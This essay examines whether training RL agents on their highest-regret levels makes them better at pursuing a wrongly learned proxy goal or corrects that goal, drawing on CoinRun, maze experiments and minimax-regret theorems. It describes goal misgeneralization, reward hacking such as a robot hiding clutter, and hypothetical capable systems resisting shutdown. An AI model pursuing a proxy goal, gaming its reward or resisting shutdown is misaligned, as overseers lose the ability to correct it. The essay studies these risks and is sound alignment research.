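# Whether training agents on their failures makes them more competent at pursuing the wrong goal

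## Goals, competence and training that targets failure

In reinforcement learning, a software agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more. Some versions keep directing the agent to the environments where it does worst. This often makes agents more skilful. The question is whether it would also make an agent that had learned the wrong goal better at pursuing that goal, or whether it would correct the goal as well.

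The video game CoinRun provides a simple example of a wrong goal. An agent starts at the left of an obstacle course and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. It receives a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and no reward for anything else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a large variety of randomly generated courses, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places that the agents could reach. The agents still ran to the right-hand end, avoiding obstacles competently, and generally went past the coin without collecting it.

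The agent was never rewarded for running right in itself, but on every training course running right also meant fetching the coin, so training rewarded both equally. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. As far as its behaviour can show, the agent's goal was to move right, not to reach the coin or the wall.

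"Goal" is a description of behaviour here. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, count behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well. The agent need not represent the goal internally, let alone desire it. (Researchers have also proposed formal tests for whether behaviour is goal-directed at all.)

A level is one fully specified environment, such as a single CoinRun course with its coin in place. The true goal is the one that the designer intends and the training reward encodes, which in CoinRun is fetching the coin. A proxy goal, such as running right, is a different goal that earns nearly the same reward in most training levels but calls for different behaviour in some new ones. Competence is how well an agent achieves whatever goal it is pursuing, so it can stay high when reward falls. When the coin moved, the CoinRun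 agent earned less reward but was still good at reaching the right-hand end. An agent's proxy return is its score for achieving the proxy goal, and this score is never used in training.

Goal misgeneralization is competent pursuit of a proxy goal in new situations after training with a correct reward. If an agent trained to fetch a coin dies at the first obstacle, it has failed for lack of capability instead. Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in a 3D world where an agent must visit coloured spheres in a certain order and learns, in training, to follow an expert bot that knows the order. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot through a landscape full of obstacles. It accumulated negative reward, where random behaviour would usually have earned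 0 or 1, even though it could observe the penalties.

Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, a condition missing from the definition in Langosco and colleagues. This seems right, since otherwise an agent that could not reach the coin might count as having the wrong goal.

Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for an agent to competently pursue the wrong goal. First, training must be diverse enough to produce robust skills, because agents trained on too narrow a range of levels tend to memorize sequences of moves. Second, some proxy must correlate with the true goal during training but stop doing so later. They regard both conditions as weak, in that almost every real-world problem meets them. The first condition is relevant here because training on failures is supposed to produce robust skills.

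### Wrong goals and wrong rewards

Goal misgeneralization is easy to confuse with reward hacking, which many researchers call specification gaming. In reward hacking, the agent earns a high reward in a way the designer did not want, because the reward is flawed or because the environment or test permits something the designer meant to rule out. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot rewarded for minimizing visible clutter, which could score well by hiding things in the wrong cabinets.

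The robot scores well on the reward it was trained on, whereas the CoinRun agent scores badly on its own. Langosco and colleagues use this difference to distinguish reward hacking from goal misgeneralization. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes them by the specification, which is incorrect in reward hacking but only underspecified in goal misgeneralization, so that several goals fit the training data and differ on new data. The two can occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a designer may specify the goal imperfectly and the system may then generalize badly from it in deployment.

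The distinction matters because training on failures uses the reward to identify them. The reward doesn't count hiding clutter in cabinets as a failure, so a search for the robot's worst environments would pass over those with cabinets. The dispute about wrong goals therefore depends on the reward being correct even in odd and rare levels. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explicitly state this as an assumption in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, and concede that in practice rewards may be wrong in just those levels.

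### Distinguishing levels and regret

The easiest example to reason about in the same paper is a mouse that searches a maze on a 13-by-13 grid for a piece of cheese, which is worth a reward of 1. In most training levels the cheese is in the top-left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner. When the cheese is in the corner, a shortest path to one is also a shortest path to the other, so training on these levels never penalizes a mouse that only seeks the corner.

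If the cheese lies elsewhere, such a mouse can go to the corner and sit there until the episode ends, after 128 steps, with no reward. This level is distinguishing, meaning that pursuing the proxy goal can reduce reward under the true goal. It doesn't always do so, because the mouse may happen to cross the cheese on its way to the corner. Formally, Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing when every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. A level can therefore be non-distinguishing even when the cheese is away from the corner. If walls shut the cheese off completely, for example, no policy can earn any reward, so the mouse loses nothing by heading for the corner.

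Rare distinguishing levels have little effect on an agent's average return. Suppose that one training level in a thousand is distinguishing and that the return in any level lies between 0 and 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner, and does so perfectly, then averages at most 0.001 less than an ideal mouse. Still, a small share of such levels can help a lot. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the agent's behaviour by placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels. It is hard to find distinguishing levels when they are much rarer than that and nobody knows beforehand what the proxy goal will be.

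An agent's regret in a level is the best achievable return minus the return the agent gets. Return is total reward, discounted for delay. If the shortest path to the cheese takes d steps and each step after the first multiplies the reward's value by γ, the best return is γ^(d−1). The following numbers use γ = 0.9 for illustration.

| Level and behaviour | Best return | Mouse's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
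| Cheese 5 steps away, mouse takes the shortest path | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0 |
| Cheese 5 steps away, mouse wanders and arrives on step 12 | 0.656 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
| Cheese 5 steps away, mouse goes to the empty corner and stays | 0.656 | 0 | 0.656 |
| Cheese 20 steps away, mouse takes the shortest path | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows show why to use regret rather than low return. A trainer who chose mazes for their low return would fill the training with mazes that are impossible or where the cheese is far away, and a mouse has little or nothing to learn from those.

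### How the training runs

A failure-targeted curriculum is training that keeps choosing or generating the levels on which the current agent falls short. The versions that matter here use regret as the measure of falling short, and belong to a field that calls itself unsupervised environment design. One of them is prioritized level replay. In the robust form that Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, gave it, each round begins with a random draw that decides between trying new levels and replaying old ones, and the whole cycle looks like this:

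1. The program samples a new level at random, and the agent plays it without learning from it.
2. The program estimates the agent's regret on that level.
3. If the estimate is high enough, the level goes into a buffer of limited size, which holds the worst levels found so far.
4. In a replay round, the program picks a level from the buffer, and the agent plays it and learns from the result.
5. The program then estimates regret on that level again, because the agent has changed. Levels that the agent has mastered sink in the ranking and eventually give up their places.

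The rule for picking levels comes from *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020). In its simplest setting, it weights levels by rank, with 1 for the top score, 1/2 for the next and 1/3 for the third, so the levels in a buffer of three would have chances of about 55, 27 and 18 percent. The rule also partly favors levels the agent has not played for a long time, because their scores are out of date. The original method scored levels by the size of the agent's errors in predicting its own returns, as a sign of how much it still had to learn, rather than by regret. The agent trained on new levels as well as replayed ones.

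The robust 2021 version used estimates of regret instead and stopped learning from new levels. Those levels have not been sorted yet, and training on them can make the agent better at typical levels at the expense of the worst ones. In a car-racing task, the robust version outperformed the original on replicas of Formula One tracks while learning from half as much data.

The weak point of the cycle is the second step, because computing regret exactly requires knowing the best achievable return, which usually means having solved the level already. A common substitute is the highest return the agent has had in that level. For a mouse that has never reached the cheese there, that return is 0, so the estimated regret is also 0, although the true figure in the example is 0.656. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026)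 describes the more general problem that the usual estimates favour levels the agent already solves with high probability and tend to miss the most challenging ones. In small mazes, a program can calculate the best return exactly by finding the shortest path, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran their grid-world experiments with both exact and estimated best returns.

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the other relevant method, ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels). Prioritized level replay can replay only levels that the random sampler has produced. ACCEL adds a step to this cycle. After the agent has trained on a level from the buffer, the program makes a few random changes to it, such as adding or removing a wall, estimates regret on the edited copy, and keeps the copy if the estimate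 is high. The idea is that small edits change regret only a little, so edited copies of a high-regret level are likely to have high regret too. The designer chooses which edits the program may make, and the choice could matter a good deal for wrong goals, because edits that shift only walls will never move the cheese out of the corner.

Both methods are usually compared with domain randomization, in which the program draws levels from a fixed distribution and the agent trains on all of them, however well or badly it does. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compares fourteen training schemes on five simulated four-legged robots that had to cross rough ground. Domain randomization over the full range of terrain was never among the best. But on one robot, the Go1, agents trained with domain randomization on easy terrain alone succeeded on 61.6 percent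 of moderately difficult random levels, against 53.7 percent for ACCEL and 45.9 percent for prioritized level replay. On kinds of terrain that none of the schemes had trained on, ACCEL did better than the easy version, with 45.1 percent against 38.6. ACCEL also starts from easy levels, so some of its advantage over ordinary domain randomization may come from the easy start rather than from targeting failure.

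### Two sources of regret

In the level with the cheese five steps away, a mouse could end up with nothing because it heads for the cheese but gets lost behind a wall and runs out of time, or because it takes the shortest route to the empty corner and stays there. Regret is 0.656 in both cases, and if it is estimated exactly, the level is equally likely to enter the buffer, but the practice that follows should have different effects. The lost mouse has to learn to navigate, which would help it reach the corner as much as the cheese. The mouse in the corner can already navigate, and can gain reward only by going for something else. Parker-Holder and colleagues describe high-regret levels as lying at the frontier of the agent's capabilities, which fits the lost mouse, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat high regret as the mark of a mouse that ignores the cheese. Each description is true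 of some levels, and the regret score alone does not distinguish them. If most high-regret levels come from poor skill, this training should mainly build competence, which would also make the agent better at pursuing any residual wrong goal, meaning a proxy goal that still governs behaviour in some situations when training ends. If a wrong goal sooner or later produces large regret, the same training should find and correct it. The main source of regret may also change during training. An agent that has mastered navigation has little regret left from getting lost, so any large regret that remains is more likely to come from its goal, provided that the program can reach distinguishing levels.

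## The case that this training strengthens pursuit of a wrong goal

The worry is easiest to see in an agent that keeps its knowledge of the world separate from its goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans its actions using two models learned from experience. A transition model predicts which state will follow an action, and a reward model predicts how much reward a state will bring. PlaNet, an existing agent that works roughly this way, generates many possible action sequences, predicts where each would lead, adds up the predicted reward along the way, and uses the totals to refine its plan.

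A mouse that has only found cheese in the top-left corner of its mazes might have a systematically biased reward model, one that predicts reward for reaching that corner. If its transition model is also poor, the mouse plans routes that run into walls and often fails to reach the corner. With a better transition model, it reaches the corner more often, whether or not the cheese is there. Ngo and colleagues conclude that measures that usually improve generalization may be useless or harmful when the goal is wrong.

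The argument assumes that the reward model stays fixed while the transition model improves. Training on failures can also correct the reward model, as when the mouse reaches the corner and finds no cheese. But when the mouse gets lost in a maze where the cheese is in the corner, training on that failure improves only the transition model. If most of the mazes on which the mouse does badly are of this kind, a failure-targeted curriculum comes close to the situation Ngo and colleagues describe.

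Most experiments with such curricula use model-free agents, in which a neural network goes from observations to actions without an explicit model of the world, so these agents don't have two separate models. Ngo and colleagues think such a network could still represent outcomes and plans implicitly, but they call it an open question how much existing networks do this. The CoinRun agents that Langosco and colleagues studied had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the actor. They found that the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value a location. A model-free agent may therefore not have a single goal in a single place, and the planner is better treated as an aid to intuition than as a description of these agents.

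### Competence and goal as separate axes

*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) proposes two axes for how well a system keeps working in new situations, instead of the usual single measure of robustness. One axis is for capabilities and the other is for alignment, meaning the match between the system's objective and the one used in training. Goal misgeneralization is then a failure on the alignment axis alone.

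With two axes, a gain in capability alone can make things worse, even though more robustness always looks like an improvement on the single scale. Mikulik suggests that for some systems, total confusion would be better than competently pursuing the wrong objective. A capable enough agent might, for instance, hinder attempts to shut it down. Langosco and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad states, whereas a failure of capability risks only accidents.

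Mikulik concedes that the two axes have no obvious measure, while the single scale has a clear one in how much performance on the training objective drops when the situation changes. This is a practical problem because a curriculum that scores well on the single scale could have moved the agent along either axis.

The diverse training that Langosco and colleagues count as a precondition of goal misgeneralization can make an agent more competent without correcting its goal. Their environments came from Procgen, a benchmark whose designers varied the layouts to produce robust generalization, yet the agents still learned the wrong goals. Which goal an agent learns depends largely on which is easiest to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect this to favor proxies, since a proxy may involve simpler features than the true goal or yield reward more often.

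In one of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent collects keys and uses them up to open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so getting keys was the hard part. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward. If a curriculum had kept choosing the training levels where this agent did worst, such as those with keys at the end of long, winding routes, the agent would probably have become better at collecting keys. But as long as keys stayed scarce, it would not have learned from those levels when to stop.

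An agent can keep using a proxy despite some evidence against it. In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner during training and varied the region's size. Training with larger regions led to better behaviour when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This makes sense if going to roughly the right area loses the agent little reward.

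### Whether capabilities generalize further than goals

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a much broader claim, that capabilities generalize further than alignment. He argues that many kinds of training teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and that a simple logical structure underlies those lessons. He therefore compares good capabilities to an "attractor well", into which a system slides from many starting points. In his view, capabilities don't determine the goals a system uses them for, and no comparable well pulls it towards the goals its designers prefer.

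The main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection shaped people for reproductive fitness, but people eat and have sex for other reasons, and when they became clever enough to reason about fitness, they invented condoms rather than pursue it. Soares also imagines a company that trains its systems in many video games and simulated environments, finds them easy to direct, and concludes that alignment is easy. The systems then become capable far outside their training and stop behaving well.

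Soares mostly summarizes this position rather than arguing for it, and the prediction is about systems that could master physics or bioengineering, not agents in mazes. Still, some of the arguments on either side also apply to simple agents.

Supporters argue that experience corrects an agent's errors of skill more reliably than errors in its goal. An agent with a false belief about a wall will get stuck whatever its goal, but a wrong goal causes no failures until the agent meets a situation where the right goal would require different behavior. They also argue that a learning process that favors simplicity will learn general principles of reasoning before it learns what people want, because a few such principles are useful across many tasks, while a full account of what people want would be much longer.

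Opponents reply that training can also correct goals, since developers train systems on data about human preferences too. Giving a capable system the right goal might be comparatively cheap, because the system only needs to be directed towards something it already understands. Training the language model GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, while fine-tuning it to write summaries cost thousands. Critics also question the analogy with evolution. People still seek food, status and children, and where their behaviour no longer serves fitness, the cause may be a changed environment more than greater intelligence.

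For failure-targeted curricula, the strongest argument on Soares's side seems to be that training corrects competence more reliably than it corrects goals, because this requires no assumptions about future systems. Almost every maze has walls and can correct poor navigation, but only a distinguishing level can correct the goal. The best reply is that once distinguishing levels turn up, it may take few of them to change the goal of an agent that can already navigate. In CoinRun, they made a large difference when they were 2 percent of levels.

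### When training cannot tell two goals apart

If training contains no distinguishing levels, even perfect performance doesn't determine which goal the agent has learned. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a lemma to this effect in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The paper is mainly about training AI systems to report their beliefs honestly, but the lemma applies to goals in general.

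Let U be the true goal, written as a utility function, and let V be a rival. Training uses a set S of distributions, which are different ways of setting up the environment. The training environment is ambiguous between U and V if, for every distribution in S,

(optimal policies for U) = (optimal policies for V).

The rival V diverges substantially from U if, on some distribution, every policy that is optimal for V scores very badly on U. Friedl and colleagues consider a training method that may output any agent whose behaviour is optimal for U throughout S. They show that if the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent V, this method may output an agent that competently pursues V in new situations.

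To prove this, suppose an agent behaves optimally for V both inside and outside S. Because of the ambiguity, its behavior on S is also optimal for U, so the method may output this agent. On the distribution where the goals diverge, the agent performs very badly by U, though it has lost no skill.

Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. If all the labels are right, an agent that predicts the truth and an agent that predicts the engineer's opinion do equally well. They differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

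Choosing levels by regret doesn't help in such a case. An agent that pursues V perfectly has no regret on any level the curriculum can reach, so the program finds no failure to train on. If the agent pursues V imperfectly, the program finds its mistakes in pursuing V, and training removes them. But the lemma also holds for domain randomization, so it isn't by itself a reason to think targeting failure is worse. If targeting failure is worse, that would have to be because it produces more competent agents.

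The lemma also rests on strong assumptions. The two sets of optimal policies must match exactly. If even one training maze in a million has the cheese where a corner-seeking mouse could miss it, the lemma doesn't apply, so it doesn't cover the more realistic case where levels that distinguish the two goals are rare but do occur. The training method must also be indifferent among agents that are optimal in training, at least as far as the developers know. Real methods favour some solutions over others, which could make learning the true goal more or less likely. Finally, the lemma shows only that training "may output" an agent with the wrong goal, and doesn't establish how likely that is.

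### The competence that adaptive curricula produce

The worry also requires that training on failures make agents more competent in new situations, and there is good evidence that it does. Jiang and colleagues trained agents in mazes with up to 25 blocks and tested them in eight kinds of maze that they had not trained on. After 250 million steps, agents trained with domain randomization had a mean return of 0.4, and those trained with robust prioritized level replay had 0.6, which rose to 0.7 after 500 million steps. The gains varied between mazes. In one, domain randomization scored 0.0 and robust replay 0.6, but in another, made up of sixteen rooms, domain randomization was slightly ahead, with 0.9 against 0.8. On replicas of 20 Formula One tracks, robust replay beat both domain randomization and the best earlier agent for the car-racing task, with less than 0.25 percent of that agent's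 training steps.

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* tested ACCEL, the method that edits levels, on mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, an order of magnitude larger than those in training. ACCEL agents succeeded in 53 percent of attempts and agents trained with robust replay in 25 percent, while all the other methods failed. With a simulated two-legged walker on difficult terrain, ACCEL reached nearly 75 percent of the best possible performance, almost three times as much as replay. In a simpler version of that task, whose training levels had no stairs, ACCEL agents managed stairs in 12 percent of attempts and replay agents in 2 percent.

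Some of the advantage depends on how complex the random mazes are, though. When Jiang and colleagues made them more complex by allowing 50 blocks instead of 25, domain randomization and the replay methods all solved nearly every test maze after about 500 million steps. A curriculum aimed at failure also won't necessarily make agents more capable. PAIRED, an earlier method in which a trained generator designs levels to maximize estimated regret, had a mean return of 0.2 in the 25-block experiment, half that of domain randomization.

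Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, extended these curricula from levels to tasks. Their system, ATLAS, generates pairs of a grid world and a formally coded instruction, such as going to a ball and then to a red square. When they drew instructions and grids independently, only 2.7 percent of the pairs were solvable. Agents trained on such pairs with domain randomization solved almost nothing, while agents trained with robust replay or ACCEL, which picked out the solvable pairs, did far better. When the instructions mentioned only objects present in the grid, 83.4 percent of pairs were solvable, and domain randomization caught up, with a solve rate of about 91.6 percent on 150 hand-designed test problems. So in this case the curriculum helped mainly by avoiding impossible problems.

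None of these experiments was designed to study wrong goals, and most of the tests could not have revealed one. The maze training programs varied the goal's position, so agents had no fixed corner to mistake for it, and the test mazes contained no rival object. If an agent failed, the score didn't show whether it had got lost or had deliberately gone somewhere else. Reaching the goal was also weak evidence that an agent was pursuing it. The best maze agents had learned to roughly follow the wall on one side, which eventually leads past every spot in a maze whose walls are all connected, so an agent that did this would reach the goal even if it ignored it.

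The walker comes a little closer to being an example of a wrong goal. Falling over costs 100 points, and *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* suggests that some agents trained by other methods may have learned only to avoid falling, without trying to move forward. One could call this a wrong goal, or one could say that the agent never learned to walk and just avoided the penalty. The return is low under either interpretation.

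The ATLAS tests are the most informative of the group. Some of the 150 problems surround the target with distractor objects. In one problem, the agent must face a square but must avoid the one behind a locked blue door, because unlocking the door makes the rest of the task impossible. An agent that went for any square it could find would fail there, so a high success rate is some evidence that the agent follows the instruction. But Furelos-Blanco and colleagues recorded only whether the agent solved each problem, so its failures don't show what it pursued instead. Training also varied the instructions at random, so no single proxy earned nearly the same reward as the true goal throughout. The experiments therefore support the claim that these curricula can build transferable skill, but they don't test whether an agent would use that skill to pursue a wrong goal.

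### How much the goal must improve to offset greater skill

Training on failures could make an agent choose the wrong goal less often and still lead it to achieve that goal more often. In levels where an agent must choose between a proxy goal and the true goal, q is the rate at which it chooses the proxy, and c is its competence, the rate at which it achieves the goal it chose. For simplicity, c is the same for both goals. The agent then achieves the proxy at a rate of q × c, the true goal at a rate of (1 − q) × c, and neither at a rate of 1 − c. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

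| Agent | Proxy choice rate | Competence | Achieves proxy | Achieves true goal | Achieves neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| After, with the goal unchanged | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| After, with the goal partly corrected | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.05 |
| After, with the goal mostly corrected | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.855 | 0.05 |

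With the goal partly corrected, the agent chooses the proxy much less often than before, but it achieves the proxy slightly more often, at 0.475 instead of 0.45. With the goal mostly corrected, the rate drops to 0.095, a far better result. If the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for before and after, the proxy rate falls only when q₁c₁ < q₀c₀, or equivalently when

q₁/q₀ < c₀/c₁.

The choice rate has to shrink by a larger factor than competence grows. When competence rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the right-hand side is 0.526, so a choice rate that starts at 0.9 must fall below 0.474.

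Competence cannot exceed 1, so the danger is greatest for agents that start out unskilled. If competence is already 0.9, even perfect skill raises the proxy rate by only 11 percent, and a drop in the choice rate from 0.9 to 0.81 cancels the increase. In practice, an agent may also be better at reaching one goal than the other. A mouse that has been to the corner thousands of times may find it more easily than cheese in an unfamiliar place, and the proxy rate then depends on its skill at reaching the corner.

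An agent that achieves neither goal can also do harm. A robot that gets lost can break things, and a car that cannot steer is dangerous wherever it is trying to go. Let H be the harm done when the agent achieves the proxy, F the harm when it achieves neither goal, and B the benefit when it achieves the true one. Moving from the first row of the table to the partly corrected agent adds 0.025H in harm from the proxy, but it removes 0.45F in harm from failure and adds 0.425B in benefit. The training makes things worse overall only if H is greater than 18F + 17B. A mouse in an empty corner does no more harm than a lost mouse, so for the mouse this training is an improvement. For a system that could use its skill to resist being shut down, H might well be that large. If the training raises competence but leaves the choice rate at 0.9, the threshold falls to about 1.1F + 0.1B. The training then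 makes things worse even if the proxy is only a little more harmful than failure, unless the benefit of the true goal is very large.

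## The case that it corrects the goal and improves the reading of intent

There are two reasons to expect training on failures to help correct an agent's wrong goal. First, a wrong goal makes the agent fail in certain levels, so a curriculum that selects for failures should find those levels and keep training the agent on them until its goal changes. Second, working out what someone wants is a skill, which broad training should improve along with other skills. The first reason could apply even to a maze mouse that has no notion of a designer, while the second applies only to agents that must read their goal from instructions or other cues.

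### Two theorems about regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalize the corrective argument by comparing two training objectives. In ordinary training, such as domain randomization, the goal is to maximize the average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Under the alternative, minimax expected regret, an adversary picks the distribution of levels that gives the current agent the most regret, and training then minimizes that worst-case regret. Curricula that choose levels by regret approximate this objective, with the program that chooses the levels acting as the adversary.

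Real training never quite reaches the optimum, so both theorems allow for an error ε. Let V(π, D) be the average return of a policy π under the true goal over a distribution of levels D, and let V\*(D) be the best achievable average. For the first theorem, returns lie between 0 and 1. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal gets a true return there that is more than C below the best possible, and non-distinguishing otherwise. C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training distribution and a larger share β of the distribution the agent meets afterwards.

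The theorem about ordinary training is that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that pursues the proxy goal optimally in the new distribution and satisfies

V(π, D_train) ≥ V\*(D_train) − ε, but V(π, D_new) < V\*(D_new) − βC.

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy optimally everywhere and loses more than C in each distinguishing level. By definition, it loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels, and it loses at most 1 in distinguishing ones, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. It loses more than C in a share β of the levels in the new distribution.

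Suppose that one training level in 200 is distinguishing, that training stops within 0.01 of the best average, and that C is 0.6. A corner-seeking mouse then loses at most 0.005 in training, which is within the 0.01 margin, so training does not rule it out. If 90 percent of the new levels are distinguishing, the mouse can lose more than 0.54 on them. The theorem shows only that ordinary training permits this mouse. Such training also permits a mouse that fetches the cheese, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not model which of the two a neural network is more likely to learn.

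For minimax regret, let W(π) be the agent's regret on the distribution that is worst for it. If W(π) is within ε of the lowest value that any policy can achieve, then

V(π, D) ≥ V\*(D) − ε for every distribution D over the level space.

The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level and has no regret anywhere. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore 0, and W(π) is at most ε. Average regret on any distribution of levels cannot exceed the worst case, so it is also at most ε. With ε at 0.01, the mouse must do almost perfectly wherever the cheese is, however rarely the original sampler put it there. If the training succeeds, it cannot produce the mouse that sits in the empty corner with a regret of 0.656.

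The proof does not use the proxy goal, so nobody has to guess the proxy in advance. It also excludes the mouse that heads for the cheese but gets lost. Where the theorem applies, a skilled agent can have a wrong goal only if it loses no more than ε by pursuing it.

But ε is a much stricter requirement here. For ordinary training it is the average shortfall, whereas for minimax regret it is the shortfall in the worst level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best on every distribution must be an approximate minimax regret policy. So minimax regret is the right target, but it is difficult to reach. A curriculum that stops early might have removed most of the mouse's navigation errors without changing its goal, and the theorem doesn't apply in that case.

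### What the guarantee needs

The theorem's adversary can choose any level in the space, so training must be able to produce distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think developers can often do this, because simulators and learned models of environments can generate a very wide range of situations. If no distinguishing level is available before deployment, they suggest other methods, such as having the agent detect unfamiliar situations and pay to ask an expert.

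The reward must also be right in those levels, and a curriculum could magnify the damage if it isn't. Suppose a bug rewards the mouse for reaching the corner in a few rare mazes where the cheese is somewhere else. A mouse that went for the cheese would have high regret there, so the program would pick those mazes repeatedly, while domain randomization would rarely sample them. A search for high regret can therefore select rare levels that corrupt the goal as well as rare levels that correct it.

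Small errors in choosing levels do little harm. If the adversary's choice always comes within η of the highest regret, the bound loosens from ε to ε + η, or from 0.01 to 0.06 when η is 0.05. But in a maze where the mouse has never reached the cheese, the common estimate of regret misses it entirely. If the adversary overlooks all the distinguishing levels for this reason, η could be 0.656 and the bound would be almost worthless.

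Finally, the short proof works only if the agent can tell which level it is in. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, although the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Reaching the goal earns 1 and failing earns −1. The agent can do no better than guess, so however long it trains, its return on average is 0 and its regret is 1 in both mazes. In the ordinary mazes, reaching the goal earns 0.9, so regret cannot exceed 0.9. An adversary that maximizes regret will therefore keep choosing the T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary ones.

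Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to such cases by adding a term to the bound. The term is the lowest worst-case regret any policy could achieve, minus the lowest regret any policy could achieve on the new distribution. For an agent that later meets only ordinary mazes, the term is 1 − 0 = 1, which is more than the goal is worth, so the bound guarantees nothing. Beukman and colleagues propose a remedy that works in rounds. Each round holds the agent's behaviour fixed in situations that arise in the worst levels, then minimizes the worst regret over the remaining levels. They prove that each round keeps the original guarantee and never raises the worst regret on the remaining levels.

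Ambiguous instructions could cause the same problem. If an agent has no way to tell which of two objects its instruction refers to, levels with that ambiguity will keep their high regret and may crowd out levels that could still correct its goal.

### Whether a more capable system is also a better adversary

Abdel Sadek and colleagues respond to the worry that a planner could get better at pursuing a biased goal by arguing that more capable deep learning systems should also make more capable adversaries. These adversaries would be better at detecting or constructing the rare levels in which pursuing the wrong goal leads to poor results, so the ability to correct the agent would improve along with the agent.

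This depends on how developers build the adversary. Prioritized level replay and ACCEL find levels through random sampling and random edits, and neither method gets better at finding them as the agent improves. The reply applies to curricula in which a capable model designs the levels, but the early evidence on these is not encouraging. PAIRED, which trains its level generator, did worse than domain randomization in the 25-block mazes.

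A capable system could also help estimate regret, because another agent that reaches the cheese shows how much return the mouse has missed. But if both had learned from similar training to prefer the corner, neither would reach the cheese and the estimate would stay at 0. An adversary that is good at finding high regret would presumably also be good at finding levels where the reward is wrong. The reply is still a reasonable answer to anyone who assumes that only the agent will improve, but it gives no reason to think that the adversary will keep up.

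### Reading intent as a skill

Suppose each maze contains a piece of cheese and a dish, and a sign shows which one earns the reward. If the sign points to each half the time, a mouse that always goes for the cheese gets only about half the available reward, however well it navigates. Its regret is high wherever the sign points to the dish, so a curriculum based on regret would choose those mazes, and the mouse could improve only by reading and following the sign. Competence at this task includes intent inference, or working out the intended goal from instructions, demonstrations, feedback or context. The more the tasks vary, the less an agent can earn with any fixed goal.

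A mouse that goes wherever the sign points is still far from understanding what a person wants, since it would presumably follow a sign someone put up by mistake. The more ambitious version of the argument is about systems that have learned a great deal about people.

Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, disputes Soares's claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Millidge mainly argues that judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about, and so should carry over to new situations more reliably. Millidge gives five reasons.

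1. In systems trained on human feedback, the part that scores outcomes is often a small network, or even a single layer, on top of the large model that does the acting. Language models can also tell ethical from unethical situations about as well as people can.
2. A system that is unsure whether something is good can assume that it is bad and will usually do fine. No such simple rule exists for acting under uncertainty, where the system has to explore and guard against error in just the right way.
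3. Checking is generally easier than producing, as with mathematical proofs.
4. People's problems mostly come from not knowing what they want or being unable to get it. They seldom mistake a bad situation for a good one.
5. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are any good at getting it.

Millidge adds that people love to discuss their values, so a model that learns from human text comes to understand those values mostly without extra effort. The blogger agarriga goes further in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, suggesting that language models are basically already becoming aligned with what people intend, though agarriga is not fully convinced.

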